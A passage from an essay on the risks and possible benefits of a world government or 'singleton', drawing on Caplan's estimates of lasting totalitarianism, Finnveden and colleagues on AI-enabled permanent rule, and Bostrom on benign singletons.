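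The power to enforce a limit also doesn't give a ruler a reason to enforce it. The bandit who could collect only 5 per cent of the producers' earnings would let them dump their waste, even if he ruled the world.

Bryan Caplan, who defended competition among protective agencies, sees world government as a route to lasting tyranny. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. The figure allows for the possibility that no world government forms, so the risk if one does form is higher. If the chance of one forming is 50 per cent, Caplan's figure implies a 10 per cent risk that it becomes a lasting tyranny, and if the chance is 20 per cent, the risk is 25 per cent.

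In a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that totalitarian governments last only if they solve the problem of succession. Contact with free countries exposes a totalitarian state's future leaders to influences that weaken their faith in the system, but a state that cuts itself off falls dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, since there would be no free countries. Competition between states can therefore weaken a tyranny as well as a useful limit on competition, and a singleton would protect either from outside pressure.

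Finnveden and colleagues reply that succession may stop being a problem, because medicine might end ageing and AI systems need not die. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. This suggests that dictators usually lose power for reasons other than ageing. Loyal automated forces could prevent many coups and revolts, so a ruler with such forces would gain much more from a longer life than past dictators would have.

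A singleton doesn't have to be a tyranny. Bostrom suggests that a good one could keep a variety of societies, which would let people compare ways of living. It could also be a machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make some things permanent, such as basic human rights, while leaving others open to change through voting and moral reflection. They add that an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades, then be made to last longer as people became surer of what they wanted to preserve. This would give people time to discover mistakes, as long as the institution's rulers did not use that time to make themselves impossible to remove.
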